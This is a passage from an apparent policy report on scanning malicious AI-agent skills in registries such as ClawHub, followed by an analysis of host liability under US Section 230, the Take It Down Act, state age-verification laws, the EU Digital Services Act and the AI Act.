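where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. If 12% of skills were malicious, as in Koi's audit, the same scanner would be right in 71% of its alarms. If only 0.3% were malicious, it would be right in about 5%. A registry that successfully removes malicious skills therefore makes its scanner's remaining alarms less reliable, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

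If the registry blocked every flagged skill automatically, it would shut out 490 honest skills to stop 180 malicious ones. It could adjust the scanner to flag fewer skills. If the scanner then caught 60% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, it would raise 218 alarms, of which 120 would be correct. The share of correct alarms would double to 55%, but 80 malicious skills would get through instead of 20.

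Requiring several scanners to agree has a similar drawback. It would greatly reduce false alarms, but ClawHub's scanners detect different things, so it would also let through harmful skills that only one of them can detect. Blocking every skill flagged by any scanner would have removed more than half of ClawHub's skills in May. Automatic blocking makes more sense for strong evidence, such as an exact match with known malware, than for a general warning from a language model.

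ClawHub blocks skills it judges malicious and puts warnings on suspicious ones. In the May data, the suspicious group made up 38% of the registry, and people who see warnings that often may learn to ignore them. Reviewing all 25,504 suspicious skills by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,250 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. The problem is far larger at Skills.sh, which listed over 1.3 million skills in October 2026, according to Gao and colleagues.

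Reviewers could start with the most downloaded skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 47% of downloads, so reviewing about 6,500 skills would cover nearly half of downloads if the counts are accurate. Reviewers could also group near-identical skills, which would have saved a lot of work in February. For the most doubtful cases, Koc and colleagues suggest running the skill in an isolated environment and watching what the agent does. They consider this the most accurate test but too demanding to use on every skill in a large registry.

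Users do little of this work themselves. In June, 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang's software could read, 85% contained wording associated with sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords. There was little sign that anyone had checked these skills, though most were presumably harmless.

Outside researchers have found many of the malicious skills that registries missed, but this research has become harder. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline, and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments.

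## When is a host liable under United States law?

When someone sues a host over a third-party agent, the host's first defence is usually Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what other people post. Section 230 protects an app store well against claims over an app it merely listed. It probably protects a company much less when the company's own AI model generated the harmful text. Courts disagree about many cases between these two, including those involving payments and recommendations.

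### What Section 230 covers

Under the central rule, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An *information content provider* is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can therefore sue the user but generally not Meta.

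Courts apply the rule by asking three questions, which the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025) lists:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service? Nearly any website, app store or messaging service counts.
2. Does the claim rest on information that someone else provided?
3. Would the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information?

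Section 230 blocks the claim only if all three answers are yes.

To answer the last question, judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, look at the legal duty behind the claim. The Northern District of California's *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025) explains that Section 230 applies if the duty comes from the host's role as a publisher, or if the host could comply only by monitoring other people's content. Section 230 therefore probably protects Telegram from a negligence claim if it ignores a complaint about a deepfake bot. But a promise creates a different kind of duty, so if a Telegram employee promises the victim that the company will remove the bot and it doesn't, the victim may be able to sue over the broken promise.

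A separate clause protects voluntary moderation. A host isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. According to *In re*, by the privacy group EPIC, Congress wanted to avoid a "moderator's dilemma", in which early court decisions threatened to make companies remove everything harmful, remove nothing, or stop hosting other people's material.

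Courts also use the central rule to protect hosts' removal decisions. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 shielded Meta when it cancelled a Canadian news site's Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The site had sued for breach of contract, a claim that Section 230 often does not bar. A developer would probably have a hard time suing Apple for removing its companion app.

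Section 230's exceptions cover federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims. States can also enforce laws consistent with it. There is no general exception for civil lawsuits by federal agencies. In October 2024 a court held eBay immune from a suit the government had brought for the Environmental Protection Agency, and the government later dropped its appeal, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal* (2025).

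### Who provided an AI's answer?

Section 230 was enacted when people wrote almost everything that online services published. If a companion chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, a court has to decide whether the message came from the user, the developer or the company whose model generated it.

For an app store, the answer hardly matters, because the store is none of them. OpenAI is in a weaker position with a custom GPT, since its own model writes the replies. Amazon is between the two when it runs Anthropic's model for a developer, because it didn't train the model or write the instructions, but its computers produced the message.

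A host can also lose protection by helping to create someone else's information. The Second Circuit requires the host to have contributed "directly and materially" to what made the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a fraudulent advertisement wouldn't count, but adding the fraudulent promise would. A host might meet this test for one function but not another, so each function needs its own analysis.

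### Listing apps and taking payments

The casino-app lawsuits against Apple, Google and Meta separate an app store's role as a publisher from its role as a payment company. The apps imitate slot machines. Players buy virtual chips with real money but can't cash out their winnings. One plaintiff estimated that he had spent $220,000. The plaintiffs say the apps are illegal gambling. All three companies require apps from their stores to use their payment systems, and they take 30% of each purchase.

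In 2022 Judge Edward Davila ruled that Section 230 protected the companies when they promoted the apps and helped developers raise revenue, but not when they processed payments. In September 2025 he reaffirmed the ruling on payments. He reasoned that a ban on processing illegal gambling payments would apply equally to PayPal or Stripe, which aren't publishers. The companies could also comply without inspecting any app by letting other firms handle the payments. That might cost them billions of dollars, but monitoring apps isn't legally necessary just because it is cheaper.

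In its appeal, Apple (2026) answers that publishers have always collected money for a work, kept a share and passed on the rest. It also argues that the payments are unlawful only because of what the apps do. The same system can process a subscription to the *New York Times*, so Apple would have to examine other people's content to know which payments to refuse.

Apple's stronger point is about monitoring, because under Davila's alternative it could avoid monitoring only by giving up a large part of its business. But Apple's argument would also protect its commission on an app it knew was illegal. EPIC, which supports the plaintiffs, argues for a narrower immunity. It says Section 230 applies only if a claim both requires monitoring and arises from the host's role as a publisher, whereas Davila treated either as enough.

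The EPIC case page lists briefs filed as late as July 2026, and the Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled since. If the court agrees with Davila, someone harmed by a nudify app could have a stronger claim against the store for taking a commission than for listing the app.

Courts have divided similarly over Airbnb. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* discusses two rulings from 2025. One court accepted Airbnb's challenge to rules in Clark County, Nevada, that required it to check listings before publishing them and to remove some. Another let New Orleans forbid Airbnb from collecting fees on unlicensed rentals, reasoning that Airbnb could still list them. In practice, though, a company that can't charge for a listing has little reason to keep it. Goldman, a law professor who generally favours broad immunity, was unimpressed by the New Orleans ruling.

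Plaintiffs have also sued over what a store tells the public about its safety. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a class action alleged that Google falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while allowing cryptocurrency scam apps. A California federal judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Claims over a company's own false statements usually survive in the Ninth Circuit, so a complaint that focused on specific promises by Google might do better.

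### Working closely with developers

EZ Lynk sold a device and an app that let drivers download software, called "tunes", to reprogram their vehicles. Other companies wrote the tunes, many of which disabled emissions controls. When the government sued under the Clean Air Act, EZ Lynk argued that it was an intermediary like an app store. According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), EZ Lynk said it made only a wireless interface and a phone app and neither created nor sold the tunes.

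The trial court agreed that Section 230 protected EZ Lynk, but the Second Circuit reversed in August 2025. The complaint alleges that EZ Lynk worked with a maker of emissions-defeating software about two years before launching its product, that it ran a Facebook group jointly with that company, and that its support staff helped drivers who had trouble with the illegal tunes. The appeals court found that these allegations, if true, supported an inference that EZ Lynk had recruited the software's makers and collaborated with them.

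Before the ruling, the trade group CCIA (2025) and others had urged the court not to exclude computer code from Section 230. The issue matters to registries because a skill may consist largely of code. The trial court had accepted that tunes were "information", and EZ Lynk lost on appeal because of its alleged contribution to the tunes.

Goldman worries that the reasoning could threaten every app store, since they all give developers technical specifications and review their apps. The law firm Proskauer also expects the opinion to affect cases about app stores and generative AI. But the allegations against EZ Lynk went well beyond ordinary technical support. Apple gives the same tools to a pet-portrait app and a nudify app, whereas EZ Lynk allegedly gave early access to particular companies that made illegal software. Under this ruling, a registry that automatically accepts a malicious skill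 seems fairly safe, but it would not be if it had invited the publisher to join, tested the skill with them and helped users install it.

In the same case, EZ Lynk employees had "liked" and "loved" posts from drivers describing how they had removed their emissions controls. The court said that what those employees knew could count as the company's own knowledge. A host could likewise acquire knowledge through its reviewers and support staff, for instance if they answer questions about a companion app that they can see breaks the law.

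### Supplying the tool that writes

Two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook are closer to generative AI. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a businessman sued Meta because scammers had used his likeness to promote fake investments. He alleged that Meta's tools determined how the finished advertisements looked. According to a later court's summary, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), this allegation created a factual dispute about Meta's role, so the case could continue despite Section 230.

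*Bouck v. Meta* went further. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks said that scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to write and illustrate their advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from these claims. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge reasoned that Meta's AI had allegedly written new sentences promising astronomical returns, even if the idea came from the scammers.

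On this reasoning, a developer's instructions to a custom GPT might count only as inspiration for what OpenAI's model writes. A request to repeat an exact sentence would be different, because the words would be the developer's or the user's.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter question this approach. They argue that courts could treat a generative tool as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. They also note that the judge could have said only that Meta *contributed* to the advertisements. A company that only contributes may be liable for aiding someone else's wrongdoing, but usually only if it knew about the wrongdoing. A company that *creates* a false advertisement may be directly liable under some laws even if it didn't know the advertisement was false. *Bouck* is one trial judge's decision, based on unproven allegations, and other courts don't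 have to follow it.

The judge also criticised Meta's automated screening. He thought even a quick look at one advertisement would have raised suspicion, and that Meta couldn't claim ignorance when it had chosen to leave the review to software. That reasoning could be used against ClawHub or OpenAI, which rely heavily on automatic scans. Goldman objects that the judge gave too little thought to when a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. If courts extended the reasoning far enough, a host that scanned everything imperfectly might seem more at fault than one that scanned nothing, which is close to the problem that Congress passed Section 230 to solve.

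### Recommending an agent

*Anderson v. TikTok* concerned a ten-year-old girl who died trying a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm had put a video of it on her personalised page. In August 2024 the Third Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar her mother's claims over the recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently described platforms' choices about what to show as their own expression, so the Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not information from another party.

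Other courts disagree. The Second and Ninth Circuits had already treated recommendation algorithms as part of publishing, as long as they worked the same way for lawful and unlawful material. According to Mondaq, a divided New York appeals court did the same in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case over a mass shooting in Buffalo. Judge Seeborg also took this view in *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day as *Bouck*. The plaintiffs there complained that Meta had spread the scammers' advertisements, not that its AI had written them, and he dismissed the case.

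An app store's immunity for recommending a harmful companion app could therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues. *Anderson* would help a plaintiff in Pennsylvania or New Jersey, while the casino ruling in California treated store promotion as protected. The difference could matter because nudify apps have appeared in both stores' search suggestions and paid advertisements. It would also matter to OpenAI if ChatGPT started suggesting outside apps during conversations.

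*Anderson* also has a drawback for plaintiffs. If a recommendation is the host's own speech, the host can lose its immunity as a publisher of other people's words, but it can still argue that the First Amendment protects the recommendation.

### Running a character that someone else designed

Character.AI lets users design characters for other people to talk to. Its owner, Character Technologies, runs them on its own model. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on the service, many of them with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

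Garcia argued that the app was a defective product because it didn't properly check users' ages, gave people no adequate way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made characters seem human. This approach helps plaintiffs because they can blame the company's design choices without proving that it should have blocked a particular sentence.

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss and didn't raise Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Google remained in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product and helped integrate it.

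The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death. The case also left open whether Section 230 would have protected Character Technologies, although the company chose not to rely on it at the start, which suggests that its lawyers saw difficulties.

Courts have accepted similar arguments about design in cases that don't involve AI. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claim that Meta had designed Instagram to addict children, according to PPC Land's *Massachusetts top court rules Meta can't hide behind Section 230* (2026). It would be harder to sue Apple this way over a companion app, because Apple didn't design the app. A plaintiff would need to find fault with something Apple built, such as its parental controls or age ratings.

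### Does Section 230 cover hosts of AI agents?

The best argument for immunity starts with the fact that a companion app's instructions, software and model all come from companies other than the app store. Section 230 covers "any information", with no exception for information that a computer generates, and its definition of an online service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A store that was liable for everything its millions of apps generated might exclude small developers, including honest ones. The injured person could still sue the developer, which is how Section 230 usually divides responsibility.

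Critics of immunity can point to the words "in whole or in part" in Section 230. When a host's model composes a message that no human wrote, it is hard to name anyone other than the host who provided it. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that AI which generates new material goes beyond choosing or digesting what others have written. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI. Hosts of agents also often go beyond publishing by taking payments, running the software and giving it access to users' accounts.

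Both arguments are persuasive, but for different hosts. Section 230 should usually protect an app store, a messaging service or a registry from claims over the output of somebody else's agent. It should usually not protect a company whose own model generated the output, even if an outside developer wrote the character's instructions. Cloud companies are harder to classify because they run models they didn't make.

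Agents that do more than publish, such as by deleting a person's files, raise another problem. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in the summer of 2026 that when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf, a person rather than the agent "accesses" the computer under the federal hacking law, but working out which person can be difficult. The candidates might include the user, the developer and the company running the agent.

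Congress could settle some of these questions. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI. In December 2025 another group of senators introduced a bill to repeal the section entirely after two years.

### Losing immunity is not the same as losing the case

Without Section 230, a plaintiff still has to prove that the host broke some other law. Few of the cases above got that far.

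| Case | What the host did | Did Section 230 apply? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino apps | Processed payments | No | Most claims failed under state law; the companies appealed over immunity |
| *EZ Lynk* | Allegedly collaborated with makers of illegal software | No, on the facts alleged | The government dropped the case in July 2026 |
| *Bouck* | Supplied AI that allegedly wrote false advertisements | No, on the facts alleged | The judge dismissed the case in June 2026 |
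| *Suddeth* | Spread false advertisements | Yes | The judge dismissed the case in March 2026 |
| *Anderson* | Recommended a dangerous video | No | The case returned to the trial court |
| *Garcia* | Ran a companion chatbot | Not raised in the motion to dismiss | The parties settled |

The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write false statements that led people to buy shares. They lost because that argument meant their lawsuit was about securities fraud, and a federal law bars that kind of class action under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July 2026.

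In the casino litigation, Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reported that most of the state laws on recovering gambling losses didn't apply to the companies. Many of these laws let a gambler sue only the "winner", and Apple isn't a winner because it receives its commission whether the player wins or loses. The consumer-protection claims from states other than California survived, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025).

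*DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (Pickup Truck Talk, 2026) reports that the government and EZ Lynk ended their case with a joint filing. The Second Circuit's opinion remains precedent, but no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Someone suing a host over a companion chatbot would also have to show that the host owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty and that the breach caused the harm. If they claimed that the host had aided the developer, they would normally have to prove what the host knew as well. Merely providing a service may not be enough for liability, even in areas such as copyright, where Section 230 has never applied. Fink reports in *Mixed Signals on the Free Flow of Information Online* that in March 2026 the Supreme Court held that an internet provider wasn't liable for infringing material that passed over its network.

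A weak case can still be expensive for a host. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it protection under Section 230. The court reasoned that the section is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Cope (2026) argues that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits as a result (*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group). A volunteer-run registry may not be able to afford years of litigation as Apple can, and might remove anything controversial to avoid it.

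Under these rulings, a store is safest if it treats all developers alike and leaves them to write their own material. It takes on more risk when it works closely with a developer, even to make a companion app safer. Courts should be able to distinguish this help from what EZ Lynk allegedly did, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the store against giving it.

### Fake nudes and the Take It Down Act

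The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required certain platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. These platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material by mistake if they acted in good faith.

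The removal rules cover websites, online services and apps that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. X clearly fits, and Telegram's public channels probably do. Private chats with a Telegram bot are less certain. An app store is a poor fit, although the Act lists games as an example of user-generated content, and apps are arguably similar.

Even if Apple's store is covered, the Act wouldn't require Apple to remove a nudify app. The duty applies to a particular image of an identifiable person, not to the software that made it. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself in a Telegram channel can demand that Telegram delete it, but her request doesn't oblige Telegram to shut down the bot. If the bot sent the picture only to the man who ordered it, she may never learn that it exists.

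The rules also cover services that regularly publish or provide such images, even if they are not forums. A nudify app or bot might qualify, and its developer would then have to answer victims' requests. Developers who hide their identity and move from account to account seem unlikely to comply.

In July 2026, San Francisco tried to act against nudify apps through Apple by sending the company a demand based on the in-app payments it processes. The city's argument resembles the theory that survived Apple's Section 230 defence in the casino cases, so the Ninth Circuit's decision in those cases could strengthen or undermine it.

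California law gives public prosecutors a more direct claim than the casino plaintiffs had. Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, lets them sue businesses that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. If a business receives evidence about such a service and keeps supplying it for more than 30 days, a court can presume that the business knew. A written demand from a city can therefore change a host's legal position without a court ruling. Apple could still argue that Section 230 overrides the state law, at least for claims about its decision to list an app.

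### Age checks in app stores

Several states have given app stores duties that apply whether or not an app is harmful. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, followed by Texas and Louisiana. The laws require stores to determine users' age groups, link children's accounts to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before a child downloads an app or buys something in it. Stores must also tell developers a user's age group.

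As passed, Utah's main requirements were due to begin in May 2026 and Louisiana's in July. Texas's law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it on 23 December 2025, and Texas appealed. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission for each book a child wants to buy.

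California passed a lighter law in 2025, due to take effect in January 2027. Whoever sets up a child's device enters the child's age or date of birth, and the operating system or app store passes an age range to developers. The law doesn't require identity documents or parental consent for each download. This approach collects less personal information but depends on someone entering the right age.

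These laws would make it harder for an app store or a developer to claim that it didn't know a companion app's user was 13. They would do less to help parents judge the app, since a parent may approve a companion with a misleadingly low age rating without learning that it flirts. Children could still reach a similar companion through a website or a Telegram bot, because the store asks for consent only when they download an app or buy something in it.

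## What must a host do under European Union law?

In the European Union, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows that an agent is illegal and leaves it up. This rule is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on companies that carry other people's material online. The DSA also sets out how hosts must handle complaints, check sellers and, if they are very large, reduce the risks their services create. A second law, the AI Act, regulates AI systems and puts most of its duties on the companies that build them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned nudify apps, and the ban also affects what the DSA requires of the stores that list them.

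### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's lowest tier of duties applies to every *hosting service*, which Article 3 defines as one that stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. Developers count as users when they upload an app or a skill.

Under Article 6, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material it stores for a user if it doesn't know about the material. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to keep this exemption. In a claim for damages, a host also counts as knowing if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. The exemption doesn't cover material stored for a developer who works under the host's control, and a court can order a host to stop an infringement even when it owes no damages.

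Article 8 prevents governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Hosts may still look voluntarily, and under Article 7 they don't lose the exemption just for doing so. Google can therefore keep retesting AI apps without losing the exemption, but it must act on anything illegal that its testers find.

Article 16, on notice and action, requires every hosting service to let people report illegal material electronically and to decide on each report promptly and carefully. A report counts as giving the host knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material was illegal. A report linking to a Telegram bot that openly offers to undress classmates would probably meet that standard. A complaint that a companion chatbot once encouraged a user to self-harm might not, because the host may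 be unable to see the message or tell whether the developer broke any law.

Under Article 17, a host that removes an agent, ranks it lower, stops its payments or closes its developer's account must give the developer specific reasons and explain how to contest the decision. This could help developers like those who complained that OpenAI had rejected their ChatGPT apps without a proper explanation, though it is less clear whether the article covers a refusal to list an agent or app.

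A hosting service is also an *online platform* if it spreads users' information to the public. Platforms must let developers challenge a decision free of charge for at least six months, and can't rely on software alone to decide these complaints (Article 20). A developer can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform (Article 21). Platforms must warn and then suspend users who frequently provide obviously illegal material (Article 23), and must take proportionate measures to protect children (Article 28).

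Article 30 requires platforms where consumers buy from businesses to collect each trader's name, address, contact details, identity document, payment account and any company registration number, and to make their best efforts to check this information. They must also show customers the trader's name and contact details. Apple's store showed far less to the researchers who tested face-swap apps, though they were presumably outside the EU. The identity checks should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, but a shell company with genuine papers would pass them.

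The top layer covers services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Every year, their providers must assess the "systemic risks" the services create, including the spread of illegal material, harm to children and gender-based violence (Article 34). They must then take reasonable and effective measures against those risks (Article 35). The Commission can fine providers up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

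### Which hosts each layer reaches

| Host | Exemption, notices and reasons (Articles 6, 16, 17) | Complaint rights (20, 21) | Trader checks (30) | Risk assessment (34, 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's and Google's app stores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telegram, for a bot that anyone can find | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if the bot sells something | No, unless the Commission designates Telegram |
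| A messaging service, for a private chat with a bot | Yes, for messages it stores | No | No | Usually not |
| ChatGPT's plugin directory | Probably | Probably | Possibly, for plugins that sell goods | Unclear |
| A small skill registry | Probably | No | No | No |

Private messaging services aren't online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. Bots are harder to classify. Anyone can open a chat with a nudify bot, so its public name and description look like platform material, but the fake nudes it sends stay in private chats. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, its public broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A companion bot in an ordinary WhatsApp chat is therefore probably outside the risk-assessment duty. A separate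 EU competition case concerns WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI assistants.

Telegram was not among the 28 services the Commission had designated by the end of August 2026. National regulators supervise hosts without this designation, and they may have little capacity to pursue individual complaints. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator took action on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year.

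A registry that publishes skills is an online platform under the DSA, but Article 19 exempts a firm from most platform duties if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Exempt firms must still handle notices and give reasons for removals. A registry that volunteers run without fees or advertising might fall outside the DSA, because the law covers services "normally provided for remuneration", although courts interpret that phrase broadly. Small registries distribute some of the most powerful agent software, yet they have fewer duties under the DSA than a shop that sells low-risk goods to 45 million people. The exemption suits small forums better than skill registries, where one bad skill can take over a user's accounts.

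### Is an agent its developer's information?

Most of what a host stores about an agent clearly comes from the developer. Apple stores the app file, ClawHub stores the skill's text, and OpenAI stores a custom GPT's instructions, all at the developer's request. Telegram stores less, mainly the bot's name, description and list of commands. All four can use the exemption for this material until they learn it is illegal.

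Who runs the model mainly determines whether the exemption also covers what an agent tells its users. An app store usually never receives a companion app's conversations, so it isn't hosting them. Telegram can probably treat a bot's replies like any other user's messages. But what OpenAI's own model writes for a custom GPT is hard to describe as information that the developer provided.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that custom GPTs nevertheless make ChatGPT a hosting service. Creators write instructions and upload files, and expect OpenAI to keep them until the creators delete them, which fits the definition in Article 3. The paper also argues that ChatGPT is an online platform, because any registered user can find and open a public custom GPT. According to Recital 14, part of the DSA's explanatory introduction, information reaches the public if a potentially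 unlimited number of people can easily get it, whether or not they do, so even a public custom GPT that few people use meets this test.

Their argument about ordinary prompts is weaker. They say that users implicitly ask OpenAI to store what they type, because ChatGPT needs earlier messages to continue a conversation. Recital 14 mentions a "direct request" only for spreading information, so they reason that an indirect request is enough for storage. On that reading, almost any website that stores what people type would be a hosting service. The case for custom GPTs doesn't depend on this argument.

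Lorente and Gardhouse discuss an opposing view from 2023, in which the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued that large generative models fall outside the definition of hosting because users request text but the model produces it. Hacker's group relied on a 2011 ruling about eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its exemption by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting sellers' offers. A company that generates the text itself is more involved than one that promotes sellers' offers.

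These positions are closer than they look, because Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output isn't hosted information and argue about what developers upload. The exemption applies to specific pieces of information, so OpenAI could be protected for storing a companion's instructions but responsible for the messages its model writes from them.

The eBay ruling is also a risk for app stores. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the same court held that a host doesn't lose its exemption just because it automatically indexes and recommends content. But Apple has sold advertisements that put nudify apps at the top of its search results, which is arguably closer to what eBay did.

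OpenAI could object that its directory is only a minor, ancillary feature of ChatGPT, since the DSA excludes such features from its definition of a platform. That objection will be less convincing if ChatGPT starts suggesting outside apps during conversations. The argument about hosting should still apply after the retirement of custom GPTs this month, because OpenAI also stores and publishes plugin developers' descriptions. A plugin's answers are harder to classify, because the facts may come from the developer's server and the wording from ChatGPT. A single sentence could therefore contain both hosted and generated information.

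If the exemption doesn't apply, a victim still needs a law that makes the host liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, may provide one. It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm that a defective product causes, even if they weren't careless. A marketplace can also be liable if it gives consumers the impression that it is the product's supplier and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU.

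### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine*, making it the first AI assistant in the DSA's top layer. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

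The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a very large online *platform*. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) argues that this could have shielded OpenAI from liability by implying that a model's output is somebody else's material. That worry seems overstated, because designation determines a company's risk duties, while Article 6 separately determines which information the company is exempt from liability for. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform on the grounds that it stores custom GPTs, and still not have treated the model's replies as hosted material.

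The label does affect what the Commission can supervise. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, counting only users of ChatGPT's search function. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If someone asks who is standing in a local election, the answer should fall under the DSA, but according to The Next Web, a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, complained that the DSA's strongest duties would not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency.

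Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more optimistic. They think the chat function could be one of the service's "related systems", whose risks Article 34 also requires companies to assess. The Commission also said it would gain powers to investigate any related system. But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, so designation doesn't necessarily cover everything a company offers under the same name.

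The announcement did not mention custom GPTs or outside apps. A plugin that helps ChatGPT search for apartments could plausibly count as related to search, but a companion that never looks anything up has a much weaker connection. To bring the whole directory into the top layer as a platform, the Commission would need to know how many people in the EU use it. Lorente and Gardhouse found no precise figure for custom GPTs.

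OpenAI may still have to examine its directory before making it more prominent. Designated services must assess risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Slaughter and May, 2026). Recommending outside apps during conversations could be such a feature, especially if the recommendations depend on a web search. The designation also gives researchers a right under Article 40 to data that is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. If that right covers the plugin directory, researchers might no longer need the unofficial lists they relied on to study custom GPTs.

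### Who has duties under the AI Act?

The AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does with an AI system. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system for professional purposes. A *distributor* is anyone else in the supply chain who makes it available in the EU, apart from the *importer* who first brings in a foreign company's system. In the case of Tolan, the companion app, the roles would look like this:

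| Role | Who has it | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | OpenAI | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if it is among the most capable |
| Provider of the AI system | Portola | Make clear that users are talking to AI; mark generated content; stay clear of banned uses |
| Deployer | A clinic that offered Tolan to its patients | Disclose deepfakes and any emotion recognition; stay clear of banned uses |
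| Distributor | Possibly Apple | Almost none |

A person who uses Tolan privately has no duties. For a custom GPT, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and ChatGPT, but the status of the person who wrote the instructions is less certain. Someone who sells the GPT under their own brand looks more like a provider than someone who shares a homework helper with friends.

An app store seems to fit the definition of a distributor. Apple supplies copies of the app to people in the EU as part of its business, and the Act covers free products as well as paid ones. The best argument against this is that EU product law often treats online marketplaces separately from distributors, on the view that they connect buyers and sellers without supplying anything. That view is easier to defend for a marketplace that never handles the goods than for Apple, which reviews apps, delivers them and takes the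 payment.

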